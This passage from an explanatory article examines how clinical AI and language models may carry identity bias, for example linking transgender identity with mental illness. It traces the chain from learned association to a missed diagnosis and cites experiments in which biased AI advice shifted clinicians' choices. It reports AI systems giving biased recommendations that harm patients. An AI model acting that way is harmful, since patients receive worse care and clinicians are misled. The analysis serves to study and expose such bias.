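Other kinds of software have already disadvantaged patients. McCalla and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for allocating extra care that gave Black patients too low a priority because it used past health care costs as a measure of need. In the Brazilian interviews, some transgender men couldn't get a referral for a mammogram because the system listed them as male. One got the examination only after explaining at length to a health worker.

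Neither system was a language model or treated an identity as an illness. The refused mammogram was also easy to notice because it was an outright barrier to care, whereas a model that suggests a mental health assessment may seem thorough.

Incident reports are probably incomplete. McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis of health incidents involving AI that found bias and discrimination among the most frequently reported harms and suggested that such incidents are substantially underreported. Someone has to recognise a biased recommendation before they can report it, but the patient may never see the model's answer, and the medical record may show only what the doctor decided.

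Harm to individual patients is also hard to document because a hospital can't rerun a patient's case with a different identity, as researchers can in a test. In the earlier invented example, a model recommended an assessment for 30 of 100 patients when their cases stated no identity and for 39 when the cases said they were transgender. If the label never prevented a recommendation, it caused 9 of the 39, but a hospital that saw only the labelled cases couldn't tell which 9.

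For any one of the 39 patients, the chance that the label caused the recommendation is 9 in 39, or 23%. Civil courts commonly ask whether a fault more likely than not caused the harm, so a court with only these figures would have to reject all 39 claims, even though the label caused 9 of the recommendations. A hospital could find the pattern by comparing thousands of patients, but only if it recorded both their identities and the model's advice.

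### From a word association to an injured patient

A learned association can injure a patient if it changes a recommendation, a clinician accepts the recommendation, and the patient receives worse care as a result. The evidence varies along this chain:

| Link | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A model associates an identity with mental illness | probes of sixteen open models, most of which show it | mostly older models and a single sentence |
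| The association changes a recommendation | vignettes in which a stated identity changes the advice | no proof that the word association is the cause |
| A clinician accepts the recommendation | experiments with other kinds of biased advice | no direct test of unneeded psychiatric referrals |
| The patient comes to harm | accounts of overshadowing by human clinicians | no patients followed after biased model advice |

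In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read descriptions of mental health crises and chose between medical and police help. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. The system's bias did not carry over to their decisions when it only flagged a case without recommending an action.

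In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without help. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a system the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Explaining each prediction to the clinicians did not significantly reduce the drop in accuracy.

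Clinicians sometimes follow advice biased by a patient's characteristics, but it is less certain that they would follow advice to make an unneeded psychiatric referral. They might dismiss the suggestion for a patient who has just injured his back but accept it for one with vague chest pain. The wording may also matter, because models in the emergency vignettes had to state whether an assessment was "indicated", which is closer to a recommendation than to a flag.

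A model's effect also depends on what the clinician would have done alone. In the heart experiment, doctors referred 30% of the stressed women and 62% of the stressed men to a cardiologist. A model that recommended referring 50% of these women and 62% of these men would be biased, but doctors who followed it would refer more women than before. The same model could lead a previously unbiased doctor to refer women less often than men.

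People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have no clinician to catch its errors. Someone who avoids doctors for fear of mistreatment may be especially likely to rely on a chatbot, though the surveys on avoidance didn't examine this.

The last link probably occurs in few patients, which makes it hard to study. Suppose the word "transgender" leads a model to recommend 9 more mental health assessments per 100 patients with chest pain. Suppose also that clinicians act on a third of these extra recommendations, and in a tenth of those cases skip a heart test they would otherwise have ordered. If 5% of the patients have heart disease, clinicians would miss 0.15 cases per 1,000 patients. A study of 1,000 patients would most likely find no missed cases, but there would be 150 among a million patients.
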